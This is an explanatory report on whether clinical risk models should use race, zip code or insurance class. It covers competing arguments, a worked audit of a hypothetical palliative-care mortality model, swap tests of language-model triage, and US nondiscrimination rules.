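Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes a simulation that removed race and ethnicity from the calculations for 6,895 centers, using data from 2017 to 2020. Of the centers with the highest proportions of Black patients, 27% moved into a better rating category. About 15% of the centers with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one. The gap in ratings between centers with more and fewer disadvantaged patients nearly disappeared, although care and deaths had not changed.

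The direction of the change suggests that the formula predicts fewer deaths for Black dialysis patients than for otherwise similar patients. Suppose 20 patients die at a center where the formula predicts 17 deaths with race and 20 without it. Removing race changes the center's result from 18% more deaths than expected to the expected number.

Whether the new rating is fairer depends on why the formula makes that adjustment. If Black patients on dialysis are healthier in ways the other inputs miss, the center had too many deaths, and removing race would hide them. But if its patients also face hardships that the formula omits, the old rating counted the resulting deaths against the center, and removing race partly cancels the error. The simulation can't show which explanation is correct.

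### The case for keeping race

Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that leaving race out of predictions would harm patients of every race. He assumes that a doctor wants the best result for each patient and has accurate estimates of risk. Under those assumptions, the doctor should group patients by everything known about them and choose the best treatment for each group. More information can't make the best achievable result worse, and it improves that result whenever it changes which treatment is best for some patients.

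Suppose a treatment does more good than harm for patients with at least a 10% risk of death. Among patients with one set of symptoms, the risk is 14% in group A and 8% in group B. If the groups are equally large, the average is 11%, so a doctor who ignores the group treats everyone and does group B more harm than good. With another set of symptoms, the risks are 12% and 6%. The average is 9%, so nobody gets the treatment, even though it would do group A more good than harm. In both cases, ignoring the group makes one group worse off and neither better off.

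Some critics say that doctors should use race only if there is a plausible causal reason for the difference in risk. Manski answers that predicting a risk requires only an association. He is right about prediction, but the dialysis ratings are meant to find out whether a center caused deaths, so his answer doesn't settle what to do with them.

Other critics say many patients find the use of race offensive. Manski knows of no research on how many do, or on how many would still object if using race improved their care. He thinks opponents need to explain why race should be off limits when doctors use other characteristics, and why the benefit of leaving it out exceeds the harm to patients.

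How doctors use the predictions is a harder problem for Manski. He argues that using race won't create inequities if doctors act in each patient's interest. The midwives' survey suggests that some don't, or that they mistake a low chance of success for a reason not to try. Manski accepts that researchers could study whether doctors act in their patients' interest, but doubts that they would reach clear conclusions.

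His argument also assumes that one patient's care doesn't affect another's. That is reasonable for a prescription, but not for a transplant list or the last bed in intensive care. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues suggest in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025) that including race may add more benefit when a hospital has to ration care. It could also do the most harm then, because a lower score can keep a patient from getting a place.

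*Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* extends the argument to a two-period model in which society can also spend money on preventing disease. It reaches the same basic conclusion, even when race is imperfectly measured.

### How much accuracy is worth

A race term can improve a model's calibration considerably but do little for patients. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) found that diabetes predictions made without race were too low for racial minorities. Adding race largely corrected them, but the net benefit was limited. Coots and colleagues applied a similar analysis to heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, and they stress that a race term's value depends on how many decisions it changes and how much patients gain from those changes.

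The gain is often small because a modest correction changes decisions only for patients near the threshold, where the benefits and harms of treatment nearly balance. If adding race raises a patient's estimated risk of death from 9% to 11%, that patient now gets the treatment that is worthwhile at 10%. By the net benefit formula, treating 1,000 patients whose true risk is 11% does as much good as giving 11 needed treatments and no unnecessary ones. Treating 1,000 patients whose risk is 30% does as much good as 222 needed treatments, but the model would have flagged those patients without race.

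A variable that improves predictions only slightly on average can still matter to a particular group. In a diabetes model for 477,558 patients, of whom 94.3% were white, leaving out ethnicity made predictions too low for Asian and Black patients. For Asian patients, the loss was equivalent to 32 correct decisions not to intervene per 10,000 people (*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*).

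### Correcting for less reliable records

Race can also help a model when another input is less reliable for one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) tested this in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, using family history of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Slightly more Black than white participants developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% versus 1.3%), but fewer Black participants reported a family history of it (5.9% versus 8.4%), and more said they didn't know.

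Among white participants, those who reported a family history had 1.80 times the odds of developing the cancer. Among Black participants, the odds ratio was 1.02, so reported family history barely helped predict the cancer. A model without race applied a single odds ratio of 1.26 to everyone. It underestimated the risk for Black participants with no recorded family history, who had 1.38 times the odds of white participants with none.

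With race added to the model, Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%. Removing race from such a model would therefore send fewer Black patients for screening, the opposite of what the coalition wants. However, adding race barely improved how well the model ranked Black participants by risk, raising their AUROC from 0.608 to 0.611.

Differences in screening and access to care probably explain part of the higher odds, but the gap in how well family history predicted cancer remained after the researchers adjusted for education, income and insurance. Hospitals could instead collect better family histories. Zink and colleagues agree that medicine needs better data, but they present race as a way to deal with the data hospitals have now.

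Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, found less clear benefits. They predicted whether cancer would return within three years of surgery for 4,230 insured patients in Southern California. One model omitted race and ethnicity, and another included them and let their effect vary with cancer stage. The table shows the results when doctors flag everyone with a risk of at least 5%, with net benefit given as a percentage of its highest possible value.

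| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| False negative rate, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Net benefit, without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
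| Net benefit, with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

When the model included race, it missed fewer recurrences in every group except white patients and was much better calibrated for Black patients. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race can make predictions less accurate for minority groups and lead to inappropriate care.

But the overall net benefit fell slightly, from 65.4% to 64.6%, and it also fell for Black patients. The gap in false positive rates between the best and worst groups grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have had a higher net benefit (67.5%) than using either model.

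This is consistent with Manski's proof, which concerns a doctor who knows the true risks. Khor and colleagues had to estimate them from data that included only 554 Black patients. Separate models for each racial group, which should have been the most personalized, had a lower overall AUROC than the model without race. More information helps only if there are enough patients to learn from. The differences in net benefit were also small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

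### Choosing the label first

Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the care management tool that predicted cost instead of need, thinks the argument about inputs often misses the main problem. His *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which Manski quotes, says that race and zip code may help a model that has the right label, but that a biased label will make a model biased whatever its inputs are. The care management tool didn't use race, so removing race could not have fixed it.

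When predicting death, a hospital should therefore decide which deaths to count before it debates whether to include payer. If it counts the wrong deaths, the choice of inputs still matters. In the earlier hospice example, a model that includes payer learns a false difference between insured and uninsured patients. Without payer, or anything else that reveals it, the model predicts a risk that is too low but correctly the same for both groups.

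The same concern applies when the label records a doctor's decision. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compared models with and without race, using emergency department data from Boston. It warns that including race may lead a model to underestimate some groups' chance of admission and suggests that race may be better used to audit a model than to make predictions.

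### The case for replacing race

Those who want to replace race accept that a model needs the information race carries but want to get it from a better source. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) recommends clinical tools that consider structural racism and social conditions. Those who favor replacement assume that race predicts outcomes because of other factors and that hospitals can measure those factors well enough.

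UTICalc is a calculator that helps doctors decide whether to use a catheter to test a feverish child under two for a urinary tract infection. The first version included a variable for whether the child was Black. In 2022, its developers replaced that variable with how long the fever had lasted and whether the child had had such an infection before. At the cutoff for testing, the new version detected about 96% of infections, compared with 95% for the old one, and was just as good at ruling them out.

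*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions' recommendations. After the replacement, 27 of 112 Black children gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Of 180 other children, 8 gained a recommendation and 35 lost one. The replacement was fairer by one measure, because detection rates became more equal, but the expected benefit to patients hardly changed (0.9504 before and 0.9499 after, on a scale based on the cost of care).

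Social conditions are harder to measure than a fever. Foryciarz and colleagues show how developers might add them to the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which uses age, sex and two kidney tests. They propose two area indices. One measures deprivation. The other, the index of concentration at the extremes, is:

(affluent white residents − low-income non-white residents) / all residents

In a neighborhood of 4,000 people, of whom 1,000 are white and affluent and 200 are non-white and poor, the index is 0.2. Foryciarz and colleagues chose it because most deprivation indices leave out racial segregation. But a hospital that uses it is still using race, measured for the neighborhood instead of the patient. That may be reasonable if segregation affects health, though people who object to any use of race in predictions would probably object to this too.

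### PREVENT's deprivation index

The American Heart Association's widely used PREVENT equations, which estimate a person's risk of heart disease and stroke, replace race with an optional measure of social deprivation. A doctor can enter a zip code, which the equations convert into the area's social deprivation index. *Exploring the Complexity of Considering Race in the Practice of Medicine* describes a class that presents PREVENT as an example of race-conscious medicine, which treats racism rather than race as a cause of illness.

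According to *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, PREVENT's developers left out race because people might infer from its inclusion that racial differences are genetic. The paper's own model includes Black race. The paper also argues that using a zip code index risks the ecological fallacy, because a neighborhood's average may not describe the individual patient.

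Among the patients in the paper, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. The paper estimates that removing race would lower the prediction for a typical Black patient by about 3 percentage points. This is slightly too high, because race had an odds ratio of 1.12, which can't change any risk by more than 2.8 points and would change a risk between 21% and 36% by roughly 2 to 2.6. The race term therefore accounts for only a small part of the 15-point gap, most of which the other inputs already capture.

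PREVENT replaces race with another proxy, a deprivation index that describes the patient's area rather than the patient. It may therefore overestimate risk for a wealthy Black patient in a poor area and underestimate it for a poor white patient in a rich one.

Replacing race with a neighborhood index has some advantages, though. Two patients with the same test results and the same address get the same prediction whatever their race, and the index reflects conditions that a city or a health system could change. It is also easier to check, because anyone can look up what goes into it. But it can't correct for a problem that affects Black patients in every neighborhood, such as doctors taking their symptoms less seriously. If Black patients have more heart attacks than predicted at every level of the index, it hasn't fully replaced race.

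### Applying the arguments to zip codes

The third premise for removing race also applies to zip code, but the first two don't, because a zip code isn't a biological trait. If a high score leads to palliative care, a model that lowers scores in some zip codes directs that care away from the people who live there. A hospital that removes race on principle but keeps a detailed zip code still has some information about race in its model.

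Manski's argument applies to zip codes as it does to race, but only if including them improves decisions. Neighborhood data barely improved the model in most of the mortality studies, and the heart failure registry was the main exception. A developer with data on a few hundred deaths may do more harm than good by adding thousands of zip codes, for the same reason that Khor and colleagues' separate models for each race did poorly.

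Replacing zip code makes the most sense, because it stands in for facts about a place or a person. If the distance to a clinic matters, a hospital can calculate it from the patient's address. If money matters, a nurse can ask whether the patient has been skipping medicines because of the cost. Foryciarz and colleagues recommend considering how long a condition takes to affect the outcome. Kidney disease develops over decades, so a patient's current zip code may not reflect where they lived while the damage occurred.

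### Applying the arguments to insurance class

Insurance class, like race, is not a biological trait, but it can change during a hospital stay. The case for removing it is strongest when a high predicted risk of death counts against the patient, as when a hospital rations beds, because uninsured patients could then get lower priority for having received worse care in the past.

The argument for keeping insurance is stronger when a high score leads to help for the patient. Zink and colleagues note that medical records can omit conditions in people with limited access to care. An uninsured patient with no recorded heart disease may never have been tested for it, so the lack of a diagnosis should be less reassuring than it is for an insured patient. A mortality model can learn this difference if insurance is one of its inputs. Adding insurance made predictions worse in the earlier diabetes study,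 but the label in that study was a diagnosis that uninsured people were less likely to get. A model trained on a complete record of deaths doesn't have that problem.

Payer may also be the easiest of the three to replace, at least in part. The disability or kidney failure that qualifies younger people for Medicare can go into the model directly. "No insurance" may stand for delayed care, which a nurse can record as the number of days since symptoms began. These are clinical facts, like those that replaced race in UTICalc. Medicaid is harder to replace because hospitals rarely record income.

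When hospitals are compared, adjustments for insurance class and zip code like Premier's protect them from blame for harm that happened before admission. But these adjustments can also excuse hospitals for giving worse treatment to patients who are uninsured or come from poor zip codes. An accurate prediction doesn't show which has happened.

### Evidence that could change minds

Some people oppose using race on principle, regardless of accuracy. But much of the case for removing it is that race terms direct care away from patients of color, which a hospital can check. If including race led a hospital to offer palliative care to more of its dying Black patients, removing it would hurt the people the change is meant to protect. A check of the older heart failure equation, which lowers the predicted risk for Black patients, would probably show that it does direct care away from them.

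The case for keeping race depends on whether it improves decisions for patients the model hasn't seen. There is little evidence that it does in models that predict death. Race did not improve predictions in the heart failure registry and improved them only slightly in the kidney failure registry. Manski himself expects that better data on genes and living conditions might make race irrelevant.

The case for replacement depends on whether race stops predicting death once a model has good social data. In the national health survey cited earlier, social conditions accounted for the whole gap in premature deaths between Black and white participants. But in the kidney registry, race still slightly improved predictions in a model that included each patient's insurance and employment. The case for replacement would be much stronger if hospitals collected data on patients' income and delays in care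 and then found that adding race no longer improved calibration in any group.

Better predictions alone wouldn't settle the dispute, because UTICalc's recommendations changed for many children with almost no effect on the expected benefit. For kidney transplants, researchers could count how many more patients received an organ, but the studies of mortality models mostly compare predictions. They don't show whether adding or removing race, zip code or payer changed what happened to patients.

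## How to audit a model that relies on proxies

A hospital can't decide whether to keep race, zip code or payer until it knows how they affect its own model's predictions. For example, a hypothetical hospital wants to use a model to choose patients for palliative care consultations. The model has 60 inputs, including race, payer and a deprivation score for the patient's zip code, and the hospital plans to flag everyone with a predicted risk of death of at least 20%. The test data cover one year and include 2,000 Black patients and 8,000 white patients, none of whom were in the training data. All the numbers in this example are invented.

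### The intended use and the label

The auditors start by writing down who will act on the score, what they will do, and how each kind of error harms a patient. Here, failing to flag a patient who dies is worse than flagging one who survives, so the most important figure is the false negative rate at the 20% threshold.

Next they compare what the model is used for with the outcome it was trained to predict. Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, lists the target definition and prediction horizon among the things to control in predictive models, along with calibration, thresholds and external validation. Suppose the vendor trained this model on deaths during the hospital stay. A patient who will die at home in four months needs a consultation too, so the hospital has the vendor retrain the model on deaths within six months.

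The auditors also check whether the hospital's records include all the deaths. The records show 940 deaths within six months, and matching the patients to a state registry raises the total to 1,000. The hospital's records had missed 24 of the 200 deaths among Black patients (12%) and 36 of the 800 among white patients (4.5%). Without the registry, the audit would have counted these 60 patients as survivors and any correct flags for them as false alarms.

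This step can't find deaths that are missing from both sources. It also doesn't show which deaths better care would have prevented.

### Finding the proxies

Inputs less obvious than race, payer and the deprivation score can carry similar information. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) compiled 32 possible proxies from earlier research and ChatGPT's suggestions, including missed appointments, night work, distance from the hospital and arrival by ambulance. In the Boston emergency data, white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same level of urgency. The language model in the study, gpt-4o-mini, treated ambulance arrival as a sign of severe illness, so it could favor white patients without using their race.

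To look for proxies that nobody listed, the auditors train a second model to predict race from the 57 inputs other than race, payer and the deprivation score. In the hypothetical hospital, this model has an AUROC of 0.72 on new patients. Without preferred language and arrival by ambulance, the AUROC falls to 0.66, which means much of the information about race must be spread over diagnoses and test results.

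The same test for Medicare gives an AUROC of 0.95, mostly because age predicts Medicare. Among patients under 65, the AUROC is 0.68, which is a better measure of whether the other inputs reveal disability or kidney failure.

A high AUROC doesn't prove that the mortality model uses this information, and a low one is not fully reassuring, since a different type of model might extract more of it.

### Retraining without the suspect variables

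The next step is **ablation**, which means removing an input, retraining the model and seeing what changes. Retraining matters because blanking a field in the finished model would give it records unlike any it was trained on. The auditors remove each suspect variable separately and then all three together. The table shows the results at the 20% threshold. In the test data, 200 Black patients and 800 white patients died.

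| Inputs removed | Deaths predicted, Black | Deaths missed, Black | Survivors flagged, Black | Deaths missed, white | Survivors flagged, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100 | 180 | 320 | 864 |
| Race | 216 | 88 | 216 | 334 | 834 |
| Deprivation score | 201 | 102 | 178 | 321 | 866 |
| Payer | 199 | 104 | 176 | 320 | 868 |
| All three | 184 | 114 | 144 | 314 | 906 |

The original model predicts the right number of deaths among Black patients, but it misses 50% of them, compared with 40% among white patients.

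Removing only the deprivation score or only the payer changes very little, but both can still matter because they overlap and the retrained model can put more weight on whichever one is left. To measure their joint effect, the auditors compare the version without race with the version without all three. Between the first and the second, predicted deaths among Black patients fall from 216 to 184 and missed deaths rise from 88 to 114.

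These figures also explain the effect of the race term. Black patients at this hospital die more often than predicted from their diagnoses and test results (200 deaths against 184 predicted). The deprivation score and payer raise their predicted risk too much, and the race term brings it back down.

For palliative care, the version without race looks attractive. It finds 12 more of the Black patients who die and 14 fewer of the white patients who die, while flagging almost the same number of people (1,628 instead of 1,624). But its predictions for Black patients are 8% too high on average. Removing all three variables would be the worst choice for Black patients, because the model would miss 57% of their deaths. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* warns that relying only on removing race can also make a model less fair.

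Some of the changes in such a table may be random, since many kinds of model give slightly different results when trained twice on the same data. The auditors can measure this variation by retraining the unchanged model several times. If the number of missed deaths among Black patients varies from 97 to 103, the 2 extra deaths missed without the deprivation score could be random, but a change of 12 probably isn't.

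Ablation can't remove information that the other inputs contain. Even the last version in the table has the 57 inputs that predict race with an AUROC of 0.72.

### How many deaths an audit needs

The hospital also treated 400 uninsured patients that year. Forty of them died, and the model missed 20, a false negative rate of 50%. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval is:

0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.5 ± 0.155

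So the true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 65%. The 40 in the formula is the number of deaths, so the 360 uninsured survivors don't make this estimate more precise. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 384 deaths, or nearly ten years of uninsured patients at this hospital. By then, the model and the treatments would have changed. Combining data from several hospitals is quicker, but it can hide a problem that exists at only one of them.

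Even the gap between Black and white patients is uncertain. It is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 18 points.

Comparing two versions of a model on the same patients is more precise. Suppose the version without race identifies 13 dying Black patients that the original missed, and misses 1 that the original identified. If the two versions were equally likely to identify such patients, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about 2 of 1,000 audits.

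A published fairness check can have the same problem with small numbers. In *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts which patients at a children's hospital will need an emergency transfer to intensive care and then die or need treatment such as a breathing tube. They compared its AUROC by sex, race, ethnicity, payer and age. The only significant difference was a higher AUROC for patients aged 19 to 24 in predictions made 12 hours ahead.

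But the test data included only 207 of these events. If they were spread evenly across patients, about 47 were among Black patients, who made up 23% of the total. At one threshold, the model identified 74% of all events a day ahead. The same result in a group with 47 events would have a confidence interval of about 61% to 87%, so the model could be considerably worse for Black patients without the difference showing up in the study. The check also used AUROC, which did not reveal the gap in missed deaths in the palliative care model that Teeple and colleagues audited.

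### Adding up the SHAP values

SHAP can help explain what the auditors found by retraining. They add up each patient's SHAP values for related inputs, then compare the averages for Black and white patients. In the original version of the hypothetical model, diagnoses, tests and age lower the average prediction for Black patients by 1 percentage point relative to white patients. The deprivation score and payer together raise it by 2 points, and race lowers it by 1. These differences add up to zero, so comparing only the groups' average scores would have suggested that none of these inputs mattered.

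How the auditors group the inputs affects what they see. If they combined race, payer and deprivation as "social variables", the total would be +1 point, which wouldn't show that race moves the prediction in the opposite direction from the other two. They should also report which SHAP method and background patients they used.

Nothing in these totals reveals that the model misses a larger share of deaths among Black patients.

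### After the hospital starts using the model

Before doctors see any scores, the hospital can run the model silently on current patients and wait for the outcomes. Tweedy and colleagues are now doing this with their model. A silent trial tests whether the model works on live data, where a test result may arrive late or a payer may still be unknown. It also measures the model's errors before the scores can influence care and change the outcomes.

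Once the model is in use, the audit has to track how staff respond to its flags. Suppose that in the first year the hypothetical model flags 100 of the 200 Black patients who die and 480 of the 800 white patients who die, as in the test data. Staff hold consultations with 60 of the flagged Black patients and 384 of the flagged white patients. So 30% of dying Black patients get a consultation, compared with 48% of dying white patients. The gap is 10 points in flags but 18 points in consultations, because staff act on 60% of the flags for dying Black patients and 80% of those for dying white patients. Changing the model's inputs wouldn't fix this difference in how often staff act on flags.

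Treatment can make later audits misleading. If an alert brings a doctor who saves the patient's life, the patient counts as a survivor and the alert looks like a false positive. If alerts lead to life-saving treatment more often for insured patients, the model's false positive rate for them could rise because more of them were saved. This is less of a problem when alerts lead to palliative care, which mostly isn't meant to prevent death.

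The meaning of a proxy can also change, for example when a state opens Medicaid to more people, so auditors need to keep checking calibration within each payer group. Ko lists this kind of drift and the burden of alerts on staff among the things to control.

### When race is not recorded

A hospital can't compare error rates by race if it doesn't know its patients' race. Researchers at the Rand Corporation argue that in this situation estimating race can help find bias in health algorithms, according to TechTarget's *Researchers Propose Framework to Ensure Equitable Healthcare Algorithms*. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census data on surnames and places:

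P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 40% of people with a patient's surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the patient's neighborhood. Adding the neighborhood raises the odds that the patient is Black from 40:60 to 120:60, which is a probability of 67%. The method assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which isn't quite true, since relatives often live near each other.

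An audit can use these probabilities as weights, so that this patient counts as 0.67 of a Black patient and 0.33 of a white one, but this can hide a real gap. Imagine 100 patients who die, each with a 50% probability of being Black. In fact 50 are Black, of whom the model misses 30, and 50 are white, of whom it misses 20. The true false negative rates are 60% and 40%. But every patient counts half toward each group, so the audit finds a rate of 50% in both. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof of the same problem in lending, which shows that the weighted method will understate the gap if Black applicants are less likely to get loans than their white counterparts.

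The other common approach assigns each person their most likely race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested it on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, predicting race from first names, surnames and zip codes. The approach labeled about 65% of the Black voters correctly and 32% as white.

Mislabeling patients' race in this way makes the groups look more alike. If a hospital's method labeled 35% of Black patients as white and 7% of white patients as Black, the hypothetical model's false negative rates would appear to be 47% for Black patients and 41% for white patients, instead of 50% and 40%. The measured gap would be about 6 points rather than 10.

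That calculation assumes that the labeling errors are unrelated to the model's errors. When they are related, estimated race can exaggerate a gap, as Xin and colleagues found. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for people of the same age and gender in the same zip code. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mixing alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the researchers measured a gap of $3.42 when they used estimated race. A likely reason is that the method tends to assign people the most common race in their area. Black voters in mostly white zip codes, where premiums may be lower, are more likely to be counted as white, which would leave those still counted as Black in more expensive places.

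Auditors who estimate race from patients' addresses could mismeasure the gap between racial groups in a mortality model that uses zip codes, because the model also uses the address to predict death. They couldn't tell in advance whether the measured gap would be too small or too large.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues propose collecting some records with known race from the setting under study and using them to improve the estimates. They also use the outcome itself to help estimate race. A hospital, for example, could include whether the model missed the patient's death. An audit can use the outcome this way because it is estimating race, not predicting the outcome. In data on 1.46 million mortgage applications, their method estimated approval rates more accurately than the standard method for all four racial groups studied. The mortgage data had no names, so the standard method relied on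 addresses alone.

The researchers suggest that a small amount of local data can help, but they trained the mortgage version on about a million applications with known race. A hospital that asked a few hundred patients their race would have much less data, and very few of those patients would have died.

Xin and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party hold people's self-reported race and run the comparison without revealing anyone's race to the company under review. They think results based on estimated race should be treated as a warning that something may be wrong, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. But self-reported data can also be unreliable if hospitals collect them inconsistently, and *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* argues that methods for finding bias won't work without accurate records.

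### Tests that change only a descriptor

Auditors can also run a **descriptor-swap test**, which needs no outcome data. They change one detail in a patient's record, such as race or insurance, and see whether the model's output changes. This test is especially useful for language models, whose output can change because of a single word in a patient's description.

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) ran this test on teams of language models that assign emergency patients to one of five levels of urgency. For each of 120 real cases from Boston, they wrote versions that differed only in the patient's race. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, which first answered separately and then saw some or all of the others' answers during two rounds of discussion. A final step turned their answers into a decision. The researchers tested all 20 combinations of five models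 and four patterns of communication.

When the models answered separately, changing "White" to "Black" changed the urgency level in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons, usually making the Black version more urgent. For one model, Llama, the Black version was more urgent in 99 comparisons and the White version in 11. After discussion, the team's decisions were still more urgent for Black patients on average in all 20 combinations. The gap was larger than in the separate answers in 12 combinations and smaller in 7. The largest gap was 0.069 of a level, equivalent to moving about 7 in 100 patients up by one level.

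Comparing accuracy or reading the models' explanations would have missed this. The decisions were about equally accurate for the two versions. In a rerun with two of the models, the urgency level differed between versions in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 written explanations for those decisions mentioned race.

Telling the final step to ignore demographics hardly changed the gap, and neither did removing race from the text it received, because the copies' earlier answers already reflected race. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of 20 combinations.

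The researchers had more success when they gave each copy a different version of the patient's description. When all five could see one another's answers, the gap between the copy that read "Black" and the one that read "White" fell by 67% to 94% by the end of the discussion. But leaving race out of the description from the start removed the gap, with similar accuracy.

Wang and colleagues argue that giving Black patients more urgent care is a harm, even though it might seem like a benefit or a correction for past neglect, because it treats identical patients differently and uses up limited emergency resources. Their study is small, with cases from one hospital and no confidence intervals, and it measured urgency rather than predicted death. Its strongest evidence is that the difference ran in the same direction across models.

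A swap test needs controls, as *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers added one phrase at a time to descriptions of 352 children in an emergency department and instructed the models to ignore details such as race, insurance and neighborhood. They dropped one of the ten models because it gave the same answer in all five repeated runs for only 3.7% of the children, so they couldn't have separated the effect of a phrase from chance. For the other nine, adding a phrase changed 5% to 41% of the answers.

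The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, stating that a child had commercial insurance changed 19.9% of the answers, and stating that a child had none changed 19.6%. These similar totals hide a difference between the insurance classes. Stating commercial insurance made the answer less urgent in 18.5% of cases and more urgent in 1.4%, while stating no insurance made it less urgent in 14.5% and more urgent in 5.1%.

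A model that ignored every added phrase would pass a swap test but be useless, so Aljohani and colleagues also added real danger signs, such as a seizure. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained for triage reacted least to social details but still responded to the danger signs.

The main weakness of swap tests is that they leave the proxies unchanged. Changing a patient's race from Black to white doesn't change whether the patient came by ambulance, so the test would miss the problem that Zhang found. In the hypothetical hospital, any version of the model without race as an input would pass, because there is no race field to change. That includes the version with all three variables removed, which misses 57% of deaths among Black patients and 39% among white patients, the largest gap in the table.

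Auditors could change race, zip code, payer and mode of arrival together, but they would have to choose which hypothetical patients to compare, as counterfactual fairness also requires. Comparing error rates among real patients avoids that choice, though it requires data on outcomes and enough deaths to compare.

### Audits in practice and the decision to keep race

US health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect unequal treatment, according to *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026). The paper urges the executives who choose these tools to set up oversight before a tool goes into use and to demand transparency from vendors. It offers a checklist to complete before buying a tool, sample contract clauses, and criteria for deciding whether to keep race or ancestry as an input. It also proposes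 a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that mainly serve poor patients, which may have too few staff or too few patient deaths for a full audit.

Other recommendations differ on the criterion for keeping race in a model. The AAMC Center for Health Justice (2026) advises researchers to avoid race as a predictor unless they are explicitly studying race or racism, but also to test whether adding race improves a model's performance. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* suggests that developers and users find out whether race or social data would worsen or reduce inequities before deciding whether to include it.

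In the hypothetical hospital, testing for performance and testing for inequity lead to different answers about whether to include race. Including it makes the model's predictions for Black patients more accurate on average but also causes the model to miss 12 more of their deaths. Since the hospital wants to offer consultations to dying patients, it has a good reason to remove race. If a high score instead lowered a patient's priority for an intensive care bed, removing race would put Black patients at a disadvantage, because their predicted risk would be too high.

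## What US rules require of hospitals and developers

US civil rights laws forbid discrimination by hospitals that take federal money, and a 2024 rule applies that ban to predictive tools. US law doesn't ban race, zip code or insurance class from clinical risk models, or limit how much a model's error rates may differ between groups. In 2026 the federal government narrowed what it treats as racial discrimination and repealed a requirement that software developers describe their models. Both changes matter most for models that use a proxy for race rather than race itself.

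### Intentional discrimination and disparate impact

A hospital discriminates intentionally if it treats patients differently because of a protected attribute, even if nobody there dislikes those patients. If a formula gives Black patients lower priority for care, anyone who reads it can see that it treats them differently.

**Disparate impact** is a legal theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it harms one protected group more than others. In the earlier example, the model that used only zip code flagged everyone in zip A, where most of the Black patients lived, and nobody in zip B. If the hospital gives flagged patients the lowest priority for intensive care beds, 88% of the Black patients lose priority, compared with 25% of the white patients.

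Under a disparate-impact theory, that gap is enough to start a case. The hospital then has to justify the practice, and it can still lose if another practice would serve the same purpose with a smaller gap. The model that used delayed care instead of zip code is such an alternative. It identified more of the deaths, and it would flag 55% of the Black patients and 30% of the white patients.

If the law covers only intentional discrimination, the same figures prove much less. Race isn't an input, and the developers may have chosen zip code only because it predicts death. Choosing it to exclude Black patients would be intentional discrimination, but proving that would require evidence of motive, such as emails. A model with a race term doesn't require such evidence, because the formula itself shows the difference in treatment.

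Payer is also neutral on its face. Federal health care law doesn't protect people from being treated differently because they are poor or uninsured, so a complaint about the use of payer has to concern an attribute the law does protect, such as race or disability. Medicare coverage in a patient under 65 is usually a sign of disability, so a model that lowers the patient's priority because of that coverage could raise a question of disability discrimination.

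### The 2024 rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. Nearly every US hospital does. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under this law with a provision on "patient care decision support tools", 45 CFR 92.210. According to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the term includes any tool, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. A paper flowchart counts as well as a neural network. The provision has three parts:

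- A hospital must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
- It has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify uses of tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination.

The first part took effect on July 5, 2024, and the other two on May 1, 2025.

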